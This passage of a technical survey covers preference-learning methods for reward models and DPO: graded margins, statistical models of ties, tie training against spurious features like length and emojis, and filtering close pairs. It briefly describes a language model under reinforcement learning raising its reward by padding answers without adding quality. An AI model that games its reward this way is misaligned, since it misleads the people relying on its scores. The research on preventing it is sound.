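Sun and colleagues got their gains without any grades, so an improvement from graded margins is weak evidence that the grades were informative. A stricter test would shuffle the grades among the pairs and train again with the same set of margins or multipliers. The improvement would survive if it came from the altered loss and disappear if it depended on matching each grade to its pair. Even in the second case, the grades might help mainly by marking the labels that are most likely to be right.

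Even informative grades can give the wrong pairs more weight if annotators use the scale differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the multilingual grades come from a separate vendor and cluster closer to zero. A multiplier would therefore give a typical multilingual pair about half the weight of a typical English one, even if the preferences were equally strong. A developer could rescale the grades within each vendor's data before training, but this would also erase any real difference between the vendors' data in how close the pairs were.

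## Experiments that treat a tie as a third outcome

When an annotator finds two responses equally good, there is no preference to grade, and the Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie. Developers deal with ties in four ways. They can discard the pair, as Meta did with similar responses for Llama 3. They can force a choice by leaving "tie" off the scale, as Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer2-Preference. They can count a tie as half a win for each response, which in training means a soft label of 0.5. Chatbot Arena has done this in its rankings, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). Or they can replace Bradley–Terry with a model that gives ties their own probability.

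### Two models of ties

Statisticians worked out the two standard models long before chatbots existed. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper (1967) started from the limits of a judge's perception. In the Bradley–Terry model, a judge in effect perceives the true gap $u$ plus some random noise, and picks the first response if the total is above zero. Rao and Kupper added a threshold $\alpha$. The judge picks the first response only if the perceived gap is above $\alpha$, picks the second only if it is below $-\alpha$, and otherwise sees no difference. This gives

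$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(u-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{loss}) = \sigma(-u-\alpha)$$

and the tie takes what is left over, which simplifies to

$$P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(u-\alpha)\,\sigma(-u-\alpha)$$

Roger Davidson (1970) started from the choice axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce. According to this axiom, the relative chances of choosing two options do not depend on what else is on offer. The odds of a win against a loss are $e^u$ in the Bradley–Terry model, so they should still be $e^u$ after judges get the option of a tie. Davidson also required the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the other two chances:

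$$P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu\sqrt{P(\text{win})\,P(\text{loss})}$$

where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. By the choice axiom, $P(\text{loss}) = e^{-u}P(\text{win})$, so $P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-u/2}P(\text{win})$. The three probabilities must add up to one, and therefore

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}+2\nu e^{-u/2}}$$

Suppose equally good responses tie half the time, so that each wins a quarter of the time. In the Rao–Kupper model, $\sigma(-\alpha)$ must equal 1/4, which makes $\alpha = \log 3$, or about 1.1. In Davidson's model, $1/(2+2\nu)$ must equal 1/4, which makes $\nu = 1$. The two models' predictions match at a gap of zero but diverge as the gap widens.

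| Gap | Rao–Kupper: win, loss, tie | Davidson: win, loss, tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 25%, 50% | 25%, 25%, 50% |
| 0.2 | 29%, 21%, 50% | 28%, 23%, 50% |
| 2 | 71%, 4%, 25% | 53%, 7%, 39% |
| 5 | 98%, 0.2%, 2% | 85%, 0.6%, 14% |

As the gap grows, the probability of a tie falls much more slowly in Davidson's model. With $\nu = 1$, the model gives the same probabilities as two people voting independently, each as if the gap were half as large, with a split vote counted as a tie. At a gap of 2, each person would pick the better response 73% of the time, so both would pick it 53% of the time.

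### How each treatment changes the rewards

Suppose the true gap between two responses is 2, and a reward model has enough votes to fit the data exactly. The gap it learns depends on how the developer treats ties and on which model describes the voters.

| Treatment of ties | Learned gap if voters follow Rao–Kupper | Learned gap if voters follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 2.80 | 2.00 |
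| Count each as half a win for both sides | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Fit the matching model of ties | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In Davidson's model, discarding ties loses data but does not bias the estimated reward gap, because the remaining votes still follow the Bradley–Terry formula. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) gives this as the benefit of keeping Luce's axiom. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes the same property as a gate, where one part of the model determines whether there is a winner and another determines which option wins. The Rao–Kupper model does not separate these two parts. The better response loses only when noise carries the judge past the threshold on the wrong side, so it wins a larger share of the decided votes than the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from the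 reward gap.

The effect of a forced choice depends on how annotators choose when they would rather declare a tie. If they choose at random, the result is the same as counting each tie as half a win for each response. But if they go by the faint difference they perceive, Rao and Kupper's account implies that the better response wins 88% of the time and the learned gap is exactly 2. The HelpSteer2 annotators often agreed on a winner between responses with equal scores, so they were probably not choosing at random on all such pairs.

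Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analyse the coin-toss case for voters who follow the Rao–Kupper model. They show that the learned gap is

$$\hat u = u + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-u}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-u}}, \qquad \theta = e^{\alpha}$$

The second term always has the opposite sign to $u$, so forced choices shrink every gap, but never by more than $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$. With $\theta = 3$, which makes equal responses tie half the time, this limit is 0.51. Close pairs lose the largest proportion of their gap, about a quarter. A gap of 0.2 becomes 0.15, while a gap of 5 becomes 4.5. The better response still gets the higher reward, so the bias affects only the size of the gap.

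Liu, Ge and Zhu propose a correction for existing data without ties. At each training step, they take the model's current gap, solve the formula for the true gap that would have produced it, and put this larger gap into the ordinary loss. As published, the procedure appears to correct in the wrong direction. If the true gap is 2, the forced choices have log-odds of 1.61. Training settles when the enlarged gap equals 1.61, which happens when the model's own gap is 1.28, further from 2 than the 1.61 it would reach without the correction.

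The method nevertheless beat ordinary DPO on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. With $\theta = 5$, it raised the accuracy of a 160-million-parameter model from 53.3% to 60.4%. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with it won 55.8% of decided comparisons with one judge and 53.7% with another. The gains may come from giving misranked pairs more weight and correctly ranked pairs less.

### Adding ties to DPO

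Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) put both models of ties into DPO in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. They use the implicit gap for $u$, and their loss is the negative log probability of the recorded outcome. For a pair with a winner, the Rao–Kupper loss is $-\log\sigma(u-\alpha)$, which is the ordinary loss with a constant margin. For a tied pair, both new losses pull the gap towards zero. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes a tied pair's gap, with positive numbers favouring the first response.

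| Loss on a tied pair | Current gap 0 | Current gap 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, first response labelled the winner | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary DPO, second response labelled the winner | −0.50 | −0.88 |
| Soft label of 0.5 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0 | −0.67 |
| Davidson | 0 | −0.23 |

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson losses push the reward gap of a tied pair toward zero, so they have no effect on the pair until other training moves its gap away from zero. Ordinary DPO can average out to the same target if the labels on similar ties are split between the two sides, but each label pushes the model toward one response.

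Chen and colleagues tested these losses on two translation tasks and a summarization task. For translation, they had the seven-billion-parameter model BLOOMZ write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of how close a translation is in meaning to a human one. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear-cut pair, and the two non-identical translations with the closest scores formed a tie, so ties made up half of the data.

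The human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts included no ties. The team therefore trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on all the pairs with ordinary DPO, then relabelled the pair with the smallest implicit reward gap for each post as a tie. About 15% of the pairs became ties. As a check, they swapped the winners and losers in these pairs and retrained the model with ordinary DPO. The win rate against human-written summaries was 60.9% with the swapped labels and 58.6% with the original ones, which suggests that it did not matter much which summary in these pairs was labelled the winner.

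The team trained with many values of the drift penalty $\beta$. The table gives the best result for each method and, in brackets, the lowest drift (Kullback–Leibler divergence) at which the method reached it. The table leaves out one run of ordinary DPO that scored 67.7 on BLEURT but produced translations three times as long as the human ones.

| Task and measure | DPO, clear pairs only | DPO with ties | Rao–Kupper with ties | Davidson with ties |
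|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, BLEURT | 67.1 (29.0) | 66.6 (18.2) | 67.1 (11.7) | 67.1 (13.3) |
| French–English, BLEURT | 76.5 (10.7) | 76.4 (8.5) | 76.6 (13.3) | 76.6 (10.3) |
| Summaries, win rate | 71.5% (57.1) | 69.5% (70.7) | 68.0% (12.5) | 71.5% (54.1) |

Adding ties to ordinary DPO slightly lowered the best score on every task, but it also reduced drift at most values of $\beta$. On Chinese–English with $\beta = 0.7$, for example, drift fell from 44 to 13. To explain this, Chen and colleagues work out that an ideal DPO model would have an implicit gap of zero on an evenly split pair, as it does before training. Every tied pair therefore holds the model to the reference model's relative probabilities for those two responses.

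The new losses kept this effect without the drop in scores on Chinese–English, where they matched ordinary DPO's best result with less than half the drift. On the summaries, at a drift of about 10, ordinary DPO on clear pairs won 63.7% of comparisons and the Davidson version won 67.2%. Each figure comes from 256 summaries and has a standard error of about 3 points, and the team used only one random seed. The pattern across many values of $\beta$ is stronger evidence of an advantage than any one comparison.

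The French–English results support the new losses less well. The losses hardly reduced drift, and the translations got worse in ways that BLEURT scores did not reflect. At its best BLEURT score, the Rao–Kupper model wrote translations 1.2 times as long as the human ones and scored 31.4 on BLEU, which counts matching word sequences. Ordinary DPO on clear pairs produced translations of the right length and scored 38.9. A stronger penalty (a larger $\beta$) usually prevents such padding, but with $\beta = 1$ the Rao–Kupper translations were 1.5 times as long as the human ones and BLEU fell to 26.1.

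The new losses were better at recognising ties. Chen and colleagues built a test set of 3,980 clear-cut and 3,980 tied pairs of translations and classified each pair by its most probable outcome under the Rao–Kupper formula. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model trained with DPO on clear pairs identified 87% of the clear-cut pairs but only 33% of the ties. Adding ties to the training data while keeping the ordinary DPO loss changed these figures to 72% and 62%, and switching to the Rao–Kupper loss as well raised them to 75% and 72%.

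After DPO on clear pairs, the implicit gaps on new ties averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 13, so the model strongly favoured one of two equally good translations, in no consistent direction. Adding ties to ordinary DPO reduced the standard deviation to 4.8 but also shrank the average gap on clear pairs from 8.2 to 2.4. With the Rao–Kupper loss, the standard deviation on ties was 1.3 and the average gap on clear pairs was 2.9, so the model separated the two kinds of pair much better.

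### Whether the ties made the difference

The Rao–Kupper loss pulls the rewards of the two responses in a tied pair together and adds a margin term to the loss on all other pairs. Chen and colleagues note that without ties this loss is the same as DPO with a fixed offset, but they report no results for either new loss on clear pairs alone. They also report none for soft labels of 0.5 on ties, which would pull the rewards in tied pairs together without changing the loss on other pairs. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement depends on modeling ties.

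Other results suggest that the margin accounts for some of it. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) also built the Rao–Kupper model into DPO. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, of which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties, meaning that both responses had the same AI score. A popular version of UltraFeedback includes such pairs but marks one response as the winner. In one example, both responses correctly say that Ninette de Valois worked in ballet, and each scores 8.5.

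Guo and colleagues report that models trained with their loss predicted preferences more accurately than models trained with DPO, both on new UltraFeedback pairs and on RewardBench, and did better on a test of open-ended conversation. But their loss also beat DPO on data with no ties, where the two losses differ only in the margin term. Their UltraFeedback test contained only pairs with a winner, so it could show whether training on ties helped the model rank responses but not whether the model could recognise a tie.

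Liu, Ge and Zhu tested the effect of ties more directly by varying their share of the data. They asked two open-weight models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, whether the two responses in each pair of Anthropic's data were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. Because so few ties would hardly affect training, they mixed them with random samples of other pairs in different proportions. The Rao–Kupper version of DPO beat ordinary DPO more often as the share of ties rose, and most clearly when the data contained only ties.

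That last result can be explained by the starting point of training. Every implicit gap starts at zero, where the Rao–Kupper loss on a tie has no gradient, so a model trained only on ties should not change at all. Ordinary DPO trained its model to prefer one of two responses that an AI judge had called equal. The comparison shows that training on such labels can make a model worse, which is a reason to remove ties from ordinary DPO but not evidence that a model learns anything from ties.

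In all of this data, an automatic metric, an AI judge or a trained model, rather than a person, identified the tied pairs. Chen and colleagues say they lacked a suitable dataset with ties labelled by people, as do Liu, Ge and Zhu. MultiPref, whose annotators could choose a tie, would now allow a small-scale test.

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) found that a Bradley–Terry reward model gave clearly different scores to the videos in many pairs that annotators had marked as ties. A Rao–Kupper model trained on the ties scored the videos in those pairs almost equally and kept wide score gaps for pairs with a winner. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same loss with $\theta = 5$, which assumes that equally good videos tie two-thirds of the time.

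### What people mean by a tie

All these losses assume that tied responses are about equal in quality, which can be false when both are bad. In the video data for *SoliReward* (2025), each video had its own label, for example for deformed bodies. Two deformed videos share a label, but one may be far worse than the other. The training data already included pairs of good videos as ties. When the team added 150,000 pairs of bad videos as ties, the reward model became less accurate, and the video generator trained with it drew people less faithfully.

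Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", and voters use them differently. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of language models that did not change in that time. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and, for the same pair of models, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share of ties did not change. The same voters became harsher over time, and measured differences in the prompts did not explain the rise.

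The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner. Many of these voters would presumably still have picked a better response if the website had made them choose. A developer who trains on "both are bad" as a tie would teach the model that the two responses are equal, when the voter only said that neither was good enough. The same label would also mean something different in 2024 than in 2023.

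Even an ordinary tie may depend more on the prompt than on the two language models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 160,000 Arena votes from three datasets, 30–40% of them draws. Rating systems usually respond to a draw by moving the two models' ratings closer together. Skipping these updates slightly improved the ratings' predictions of later votes, even though those votes still included draws. With Bradley–Terry ratings for search assistants, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference. The result fits Davidson's model, in which counting ties as half-wins shrinks the gaps between ratings and discarding ties does not.

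Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If a user asks for the capital of France, any competent model will give the right answer, so a draw gives little information about which model is stronger. The gap between the models' ratings had little effect on how often they drew, except in the tenth of votes with the largest gap, where draws were 4–11% less likely.

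Ties may still be related to closeness, because Davidson's model also predicts a weak effect for gaps of ordinary size. If one language model wins 76% of its decided votes against another, the two should tie 46% of the time, compared with 50% for equal models, a relative reduction of 8%. The gap between two models' ratings also averages over many prompts, as do the gaps Jha measured, so it can differ from the gap between two particular responses. For training, it matters whether those two responses are equally good, and on easy factual questions a draw may be an accurate label.

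### Testing reward models on equally good answers

Most tests of reward models check only whether the better response gets the higher score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) added a test of how reward models score equally correct answers. It has 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and many wrong ones. A reward model gets credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one. It gets more if the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. A model that gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and the best wrong answer 1.0 meets both conditions. If it gave "red" 7.0, it would still rank the answers correctly, but the gap between the two right answers (4.4) would be larger than the gap between "green" and the wrong answer (1.6).

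Malik and colleagues give a practical reason for the second requirement. In reinforcement learning, a reward model with a strong preference for "red" would train the language model to stop giving the other six right answers, and this pressure could exceed the pressure to be correct. Their experiments did not test whether reward models that score higher on ties prevent this loss of variety. When they used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on other benchmarks, scores on ties predicted success less well than overall scores did, but none of those benchmarks measured how well a model handles ties.

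Reward models can evidently learn to give similar scores to simple correct answers without a special loss for ties, from pairs that all have a winner. The team trained its reward models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and one of its 70-billion-parameter models scored 88.3 out of 100 on the ties test, close to the highest score among the leading models, 90.6. Training data made a large difference. Reward models based on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.4 with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both combined. The model with the highest overall score on RewardBench 2 scored only 81.2 on ties. No comparison in the study isolates the effect of a loss for ties.

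Reward models that write out a rating in words or digits have the opposite problem, because their coarse scales produce ties. The model in *IRPM* (2026) gave both responses the same score on 8.2% of test pairs that had a correct winner. *IRPM* gave half credit for these pairs, the average score from guessing. Averaging eight ratings of each response removed most of the ties, so for most of these pairs the model could tell the responses apart, but a single rating was too coarse to show the difference.

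## Experiments that use ties to correct for length and flattery

Reward models often score answers higher because they are long or flatter the user. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* treats both as the same problem, in which a model relies on a spurious feature, a property that predicts the labels without making a response better. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson losses use a tie to record that two responses are equally good. Tie training uses ties to teach a model which differences between responses should not affect the reward.

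### Two routes to a spurious preference

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, introduced tie training along with a theory of how preference data teach spurious features. They divide the features of a response into causal ones, which determine its quality, and spurious ones. In the simplest case there is one of each, say quality and length. For each training pair, let $c$ be how much better the preferred response is in quality and $s$ how much longer it is. As long as the implicit gaps stay small, a straight line can stand in for the logistic function, and DPO settles on a weight for length of

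$$w_s = \frac{2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s] - \mathbb{E}[cs]\,\mathbb{E}[c]\big)}{\mathbb{E}[c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s^2] - \mathbb{E}[cs]^2}$$

where $w_s$ is the amount that one unit of extra length adds to the implicit gap. The first route to a spurious preference runs through $\mathbb{E}[s]$, which is positive if preferred responses are longer on average, so that length predicts the winner directly. The second runs through $\mathbb{E}[cs]$, which measures how far differences in length go together with differences in quality. The model then credits length with some of what quality explains, or the reverse.

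Let $c$ and $s$ be the differences in quality and length between the preferred and rejected responses. Suppose $\mathbb{E}[c^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[s^2]$ are both 1, $\mathbb{E}[c]$ is 0.4, $\mathbb{E}[s]$ is 0.3 and $\mathbb{E}[cs]$ is 0.5. The model then gives quality a weight of 0.67 and length a weight of 0.27. A developer might try to remove the weight on length by balancing the data so that preferred and rejected responses are equally long on average. This sets $\mathbb{E}[s]$ to 0, but the weight on length becomes −0.53. Better responses still tend to be longer in these data, so the model penalizes length to fit the lack of an average length difference.

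*A Long Way to Go* (2023) tested balancing on real preference data. On one dataset the reward model kept its length bias, and on another the trained language model wrote shorter outputs than it did before preference training.

More data of the same kind does not help, because the averages in the formula do not depend on the number of pairs. Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network, then reversed the correlation between spurious features and quality. The network then ranked about 25% of pairs correctly, whether it had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

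Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning that it is zero only if the two terms in the numerator cancel exactly. In the example, they cancel when $\mathbb{E}[s]$ is 0.2. Exact cancellation doesn't require a coincidence, however. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and respond only to quality, and the model being trained can measure quality perfectly, then ordinary logistic regression drives the weight on length to zero, given enough data and training.

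Real preference data probably break at least one of these conditions. Annotators may reward length for its own sake, or quality may be so hard to judge from the text that length is a useful clue. Training may also stop too early. Even when annotators respond only to causal features, the first gradient step raises the weight on any feature that winning responses have more of. When Moya and colleagues simulated this, the spurious weights rose early and then drifted down.

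Rewarding length does little harm as long as longer answers are better. Reinforcement learning can break that correlation, because a language model can raise its score by adding words without adding quality.

Preference data can contain spurious features besides length and flattery, which are the best known. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared DPO on responses from a single pair of language models with DPO on responses from a larger pool. The prompts and the underlying quality gap were the same, but implicit reward accuracy differed by about 27%. This suggests that the model trained on the single pair had partly learned to recognise which model wrote a response.

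### What a tie with random labels does

In tie training, a developer adds pairs whose responses are equally good but differ in spurious features, and picks the "winner" of each by the toss of a coin. The loss stays the same. Let $m$ be the implicit gap in favour of the longer response. Averaged over the two possible labels, the DPO loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

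which is lowest at $m = 0$. The two responses have the same quality, so the only way to lower this loss is to stop rewarding the difference in length. If $d$ lists the differences in all the spurious features, the gradient with respect to their weights is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)\,d$$

and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. On average, random labels have the same effect as a soft label of 0.5. What is new in tie training is the deliberate use of pairs that differ in spurious features.

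As with the Rao–Kupper and Davidson losses, a tie has no effect on a model that is already indifferent between the two responses. Ties therefore affect training only after the model has begun to learn the spurious feature from the ordinary pairs.

Ties can also increase the weight the model puts on quality. In the earlier example, suppose ties make up 30% of the data and the tied responses differ widely in length, with an average squared difference of 5. The weight on length falls from 0.27 to 0.07, and the weight on quality rises from 0.67 to 0.77. The weight on quality would be 0.80 if length were not an input to the model. Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with five causal and five spurious features. They also found that near-ties with small random differences in quality worked almost as well.

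### The first tests

Moya and colleagues then tried tie training on the small neural network. When ties made up a quarter of the data, the network's accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from about 25% to about 70%.

In a test with a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose between two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Spurious details such as building age, lobby size and number of employees correlated almost perfectly with quality in the training data. The researchers trained the model with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs, with or without ties, and tested it on pairs in which the correlation was intact, removed or reversed. In the "high-contrast" ties, one hotel had the most attractive spurious details and the other had the least attractive.

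| Training data | Correlation intact | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With 30% low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With 30% high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The models trained with ties saw more data, but the amount of data cannot explain why high-contrast ties did better than the same number of low-contrast ones. In a separate set of runs, raising the share of ties from zero to 10% improved accuracy under the reversed correlation by 11.4 percentage points, and raising it further to 50% added only another 10.9.

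In the table, the model trained on high-contrast ties did almost four points better when the correlation between spurious details and quality was reversed than when it was removed. A model that ignored those details should do equally well in both cases, so this one may have learned to count attractive details slightly against a hotel.

### Choosing which ties to use

Ties differ in how much they correct. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, worked out how to pick the most useful ones from a large pool. They measure a model's reliance on spurious features by $E$, the average square of the part of the gap that comes from those features. They then ask how much $E$ would fall if the developer added tie $j$ to the $N$ ordinary pairs and retrained. For a linear model, the answer is approximately

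$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m_j}{2}\Big)\,\big\langle \nabla_s E,\; K_s^{-1} d_j\big\rangle$$

This expression is the tie's influence. The tanh term is the strength of the tie's push, and the term in angle brackets measures whether the push is in a direction that reduces $E$. $\nabla_s E$ is the direction in which $E$ rises fastest, and $K_s$ describes how strongly the ordinary pairs resist a change in the spurious weights. A tie can have negative influence, for example if it reduces the reward for one spurious feature but raises the reward for another that matters more.

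Computing the influence requires knowledge of the spurious features and of the curvature of the loss. A much cheaper rule is to take the ties with the largest absolute implicit gap $|m_j|$, which a developer can read off by running the model and its reference on each response. Moya, Matlia and colleagues prove that this is the best rule based on gaps alone if the differences $d_j$ follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variances and correlations as in the ordinary pairs. The expected influence is then proportional to

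$$m_j\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m_j}{2}\Big)$$

so a tie with a gap of 2 should help about 12 times as much as a tie with a gap of 0.5.

With only one spurious feature, the linear theory gives the same ranking without assuming a normal distribution. The assumption matters more with several features. If nearly all the ties in a pool differ in length and few differ in flattery, the rule may use the whole budget to correct for length. Both rankings score each tie separately, although training on one tie shrinks the gap on similar ones.

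In the linear experiments, when the team added single ties and retrained, the influence formula correctly predicted whether $E$ would rise or fall for 99.8% of them. With 100 ties, the low-compute rule reached the accuracy that random selection reached with about 300. In a neural network given the features in scrambled form, 500 ties chosen by the low-compute rule did better than 1,500 random ones.

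The team then trained the same small Llama model on two tasks. One was a new version of the hotel task, in which each tie showed the same hotel with different spurious details. The other used pairs of safe and unsafe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF. The safe response always won, and the researchers inserted blue diamond emojis so that the safe response usually had more of them. Each tie paired a safe response containing diamonds with the same response without them. The table shows accuracy on test pairs in which the spurious features carried no information about the winner.

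| Task | No ties | Random ties | Ties with the largest gaps | All ties in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (100 of 500 ties) | 71.0% | 77.1% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| Hotels (500 of 2,000 ties) | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Emojis (500 of 2,000 ties) | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

The differences were larger when the researchers reversed the correlation. On hotels, 500 selected ties gave 92.1% and 500 random ones gave 74.6%. On emojis, they gave 68.4% and 59.3%. An estimate of the full influence formula did no better than the rule that needs less compute on hotels, and slightly worse on emojis. Selected ties also beat random ones on both tasks in a single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B.

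These gains depended on retraining from the original model, which gave a typical gap of 0.7 between two equally good hotels. When the team instead continued from the model already trained on ordinary pairs and added all the hotel ties, accuracy was 86.9% and the typical gap widened slightly, from 5.2 to 5.7. A developer who notices a bias in a finished model may therefore have to repeat the preference training to remove it.

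Ties also lowered accuracy on test pairs like the training data, where the spurious features still helped to predict the winner. With all the emoji ties, accuracy on these pairs fell from 96.1% to 92.6%.

Neither team tested tie training on real length bias or flattery. Lobby sizes and blue diamonds are easy to change without changing the rest of the text. Length is much harder to change on its own because a longer answer usually contains more information, and flattery can change what an answer claims.

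### Neutral pairs and other corrections

An earlier paper, *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), creates ties with little extra work by taking two responses written for other prompts and labelling them a tie for the current prompt. If the user asks about painkillers, a long, neatly formatted answer about gardening is no better than a short one about tax. A reward model that prefers the gardening answer must be responding to something other than relevance, such as length or formatting. *RRM* also adds pairs in which a response to the current prompt beats one written for another prompt.

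Training with both kinds of pair raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma 2 from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench. The team then used DPO to train language models on responses that the reward models had labelled. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model and 52.5% with the new one. These tests are more realistic than the hotel and emoji tasks, but they don't separate the effects of the two kinds of pair.

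Neutral pairs do not require anyone to name the spurious feature or judge quality. But two irrelevant responses can differ in more than style. If one is accurate and polite and the other is neither, labelling them a tie teaches the reward model to ignore accuracy and politeness. Moya, Matlia and colleagues note that their theory does not cover such pairs, because it requires the two responses to have the same causal features.

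Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, look for ties already in a dataset. To help a model recall newly learned facts, they paired the model's own answer with a reference answer, which they labeled the winner. About two-thirds of the model's answers were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Ordinary DPO trained the model against these answers too, and accuracy did not improve.

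Their method uses an AI judge to find the pairs that differ only in style, then reverses the labels of those pairs. With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, each reversed pair gets a weight of 2/3, so the push towards the reference style (2 × 1) equals the push away from it (3 × 2/3). Training this way improved accuracy, but the cancellation is exact only at the start of training and assumes that the style difference is the same in every pair. Random labels need neither condition, because they pull each gap towards zero whatever its size.

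Other researchers change the training objective instead of the data. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a regularisation term to the reward model's loss and reports better results than with a simple length penalty. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits the relation between length and reward and finds that it is not linear. A fixed penalty per word would therefore be too strong at some lengths and too weak at others. A developer using ties does not need to know the shape of the bias, but the ties would have to cover the whole range of lengths.

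### Producing pairs that are equally good

Tie training needs pairs that really are equal in quality. A formula guaranteed this for the hotels, but no such formula exists for medical advice. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, suggest two sources of ties. Developers can let annotators declare ties and keep the tied pairs, which many developers now discard, or they can ask a language model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality and have people or AI judges check the result. Developers don't have to list the spurious features, because labelling the ties at random reduces the reward for any feature that differs within them.

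Annotators who are biased when they pick winners will also be biased when they declare ties. Suppose they treat an extra 100 words as worth 0.2 in reward. They will then declare a tie when one response is 100 words longer but really 0.2 worse. Random labels on such pairs teach the model to score the two responses equally, so it learns the same bias toward length. Thornley and colleagues accept that training on ties built by careful judges can correct for the errors of hasty judges, but not for errors that the careful judges share.

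Even imperfect ties may be safer than forced choices. If annotators who must choose between equally good responses pick the longer one 60% of the time, ordinary training teaches the model a gap of 0.4 in favour of the longer response. Labelling those pairs by coin toss would teach it a gap of zero. Thornley and colleagues argue that spurious features corrupt exactly this kind of judgement between near-equal responses.

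Developers could also collect pairs in which the better response is the shorter or less flattering one. Training on such a pair always reduces the model's preference for length or flattery. If the model scores the longer response 0.2 higher, one such label has a weight of 0.55, while a randomly labelled tie has an average weight of only 0.05. But these pairs work only for features that a developer can name, and too many of them would train the model to penalise length, whereas ties have no average effect once the gap in scores reaches zero.

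False ties are especially dangerous for the rule that picks the largest gaps. In the hotel and emoji tasks, every gap between tied responses was an error, because the researchers had built the pairs to be equal. When people declare the ties, a wide gap can also mean that the model has detected a real difference that the annotators missed. For example, hurried annotators might call A and D a tie, although D gives a dangerous maximum dose. A model that had learned to detect the error would show a wide gap, so the rule would select this pair early, and training on it would teach the model to ignore the dose. Developers could reduce this risk by having experts check the selected ties before training, which would cost much less than checking the whole pool.

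## Experiments that train on close or clear-cut pairs

Some methods remove pairs from a dataset rather than adding ties to it. They usually filter by the gap between the two responses, as Meta did for Llama 3 when it dropped pairs whose preferences were graded as weak. Some researchers who tested such filters got the best results from clear-cut pairs, and others from pairs they call close or difficult. They measure closeness in different ways, and some of the "difficult" pairs are not close.

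### Subsets with different rated gaps

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* compares close and clear-cut pairs directly. The team divided UltraFeedback into three parts by rated gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and used DPO to train a separate copy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each sample. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose with the rated gap, both with and without the adjustment for response length. Training loss also fell faster on the clear-cut pairs, but this is weaker evidence, because a pair whose responses are easy to tell apart is easy to fit whether or not training on it improves the model's writing.

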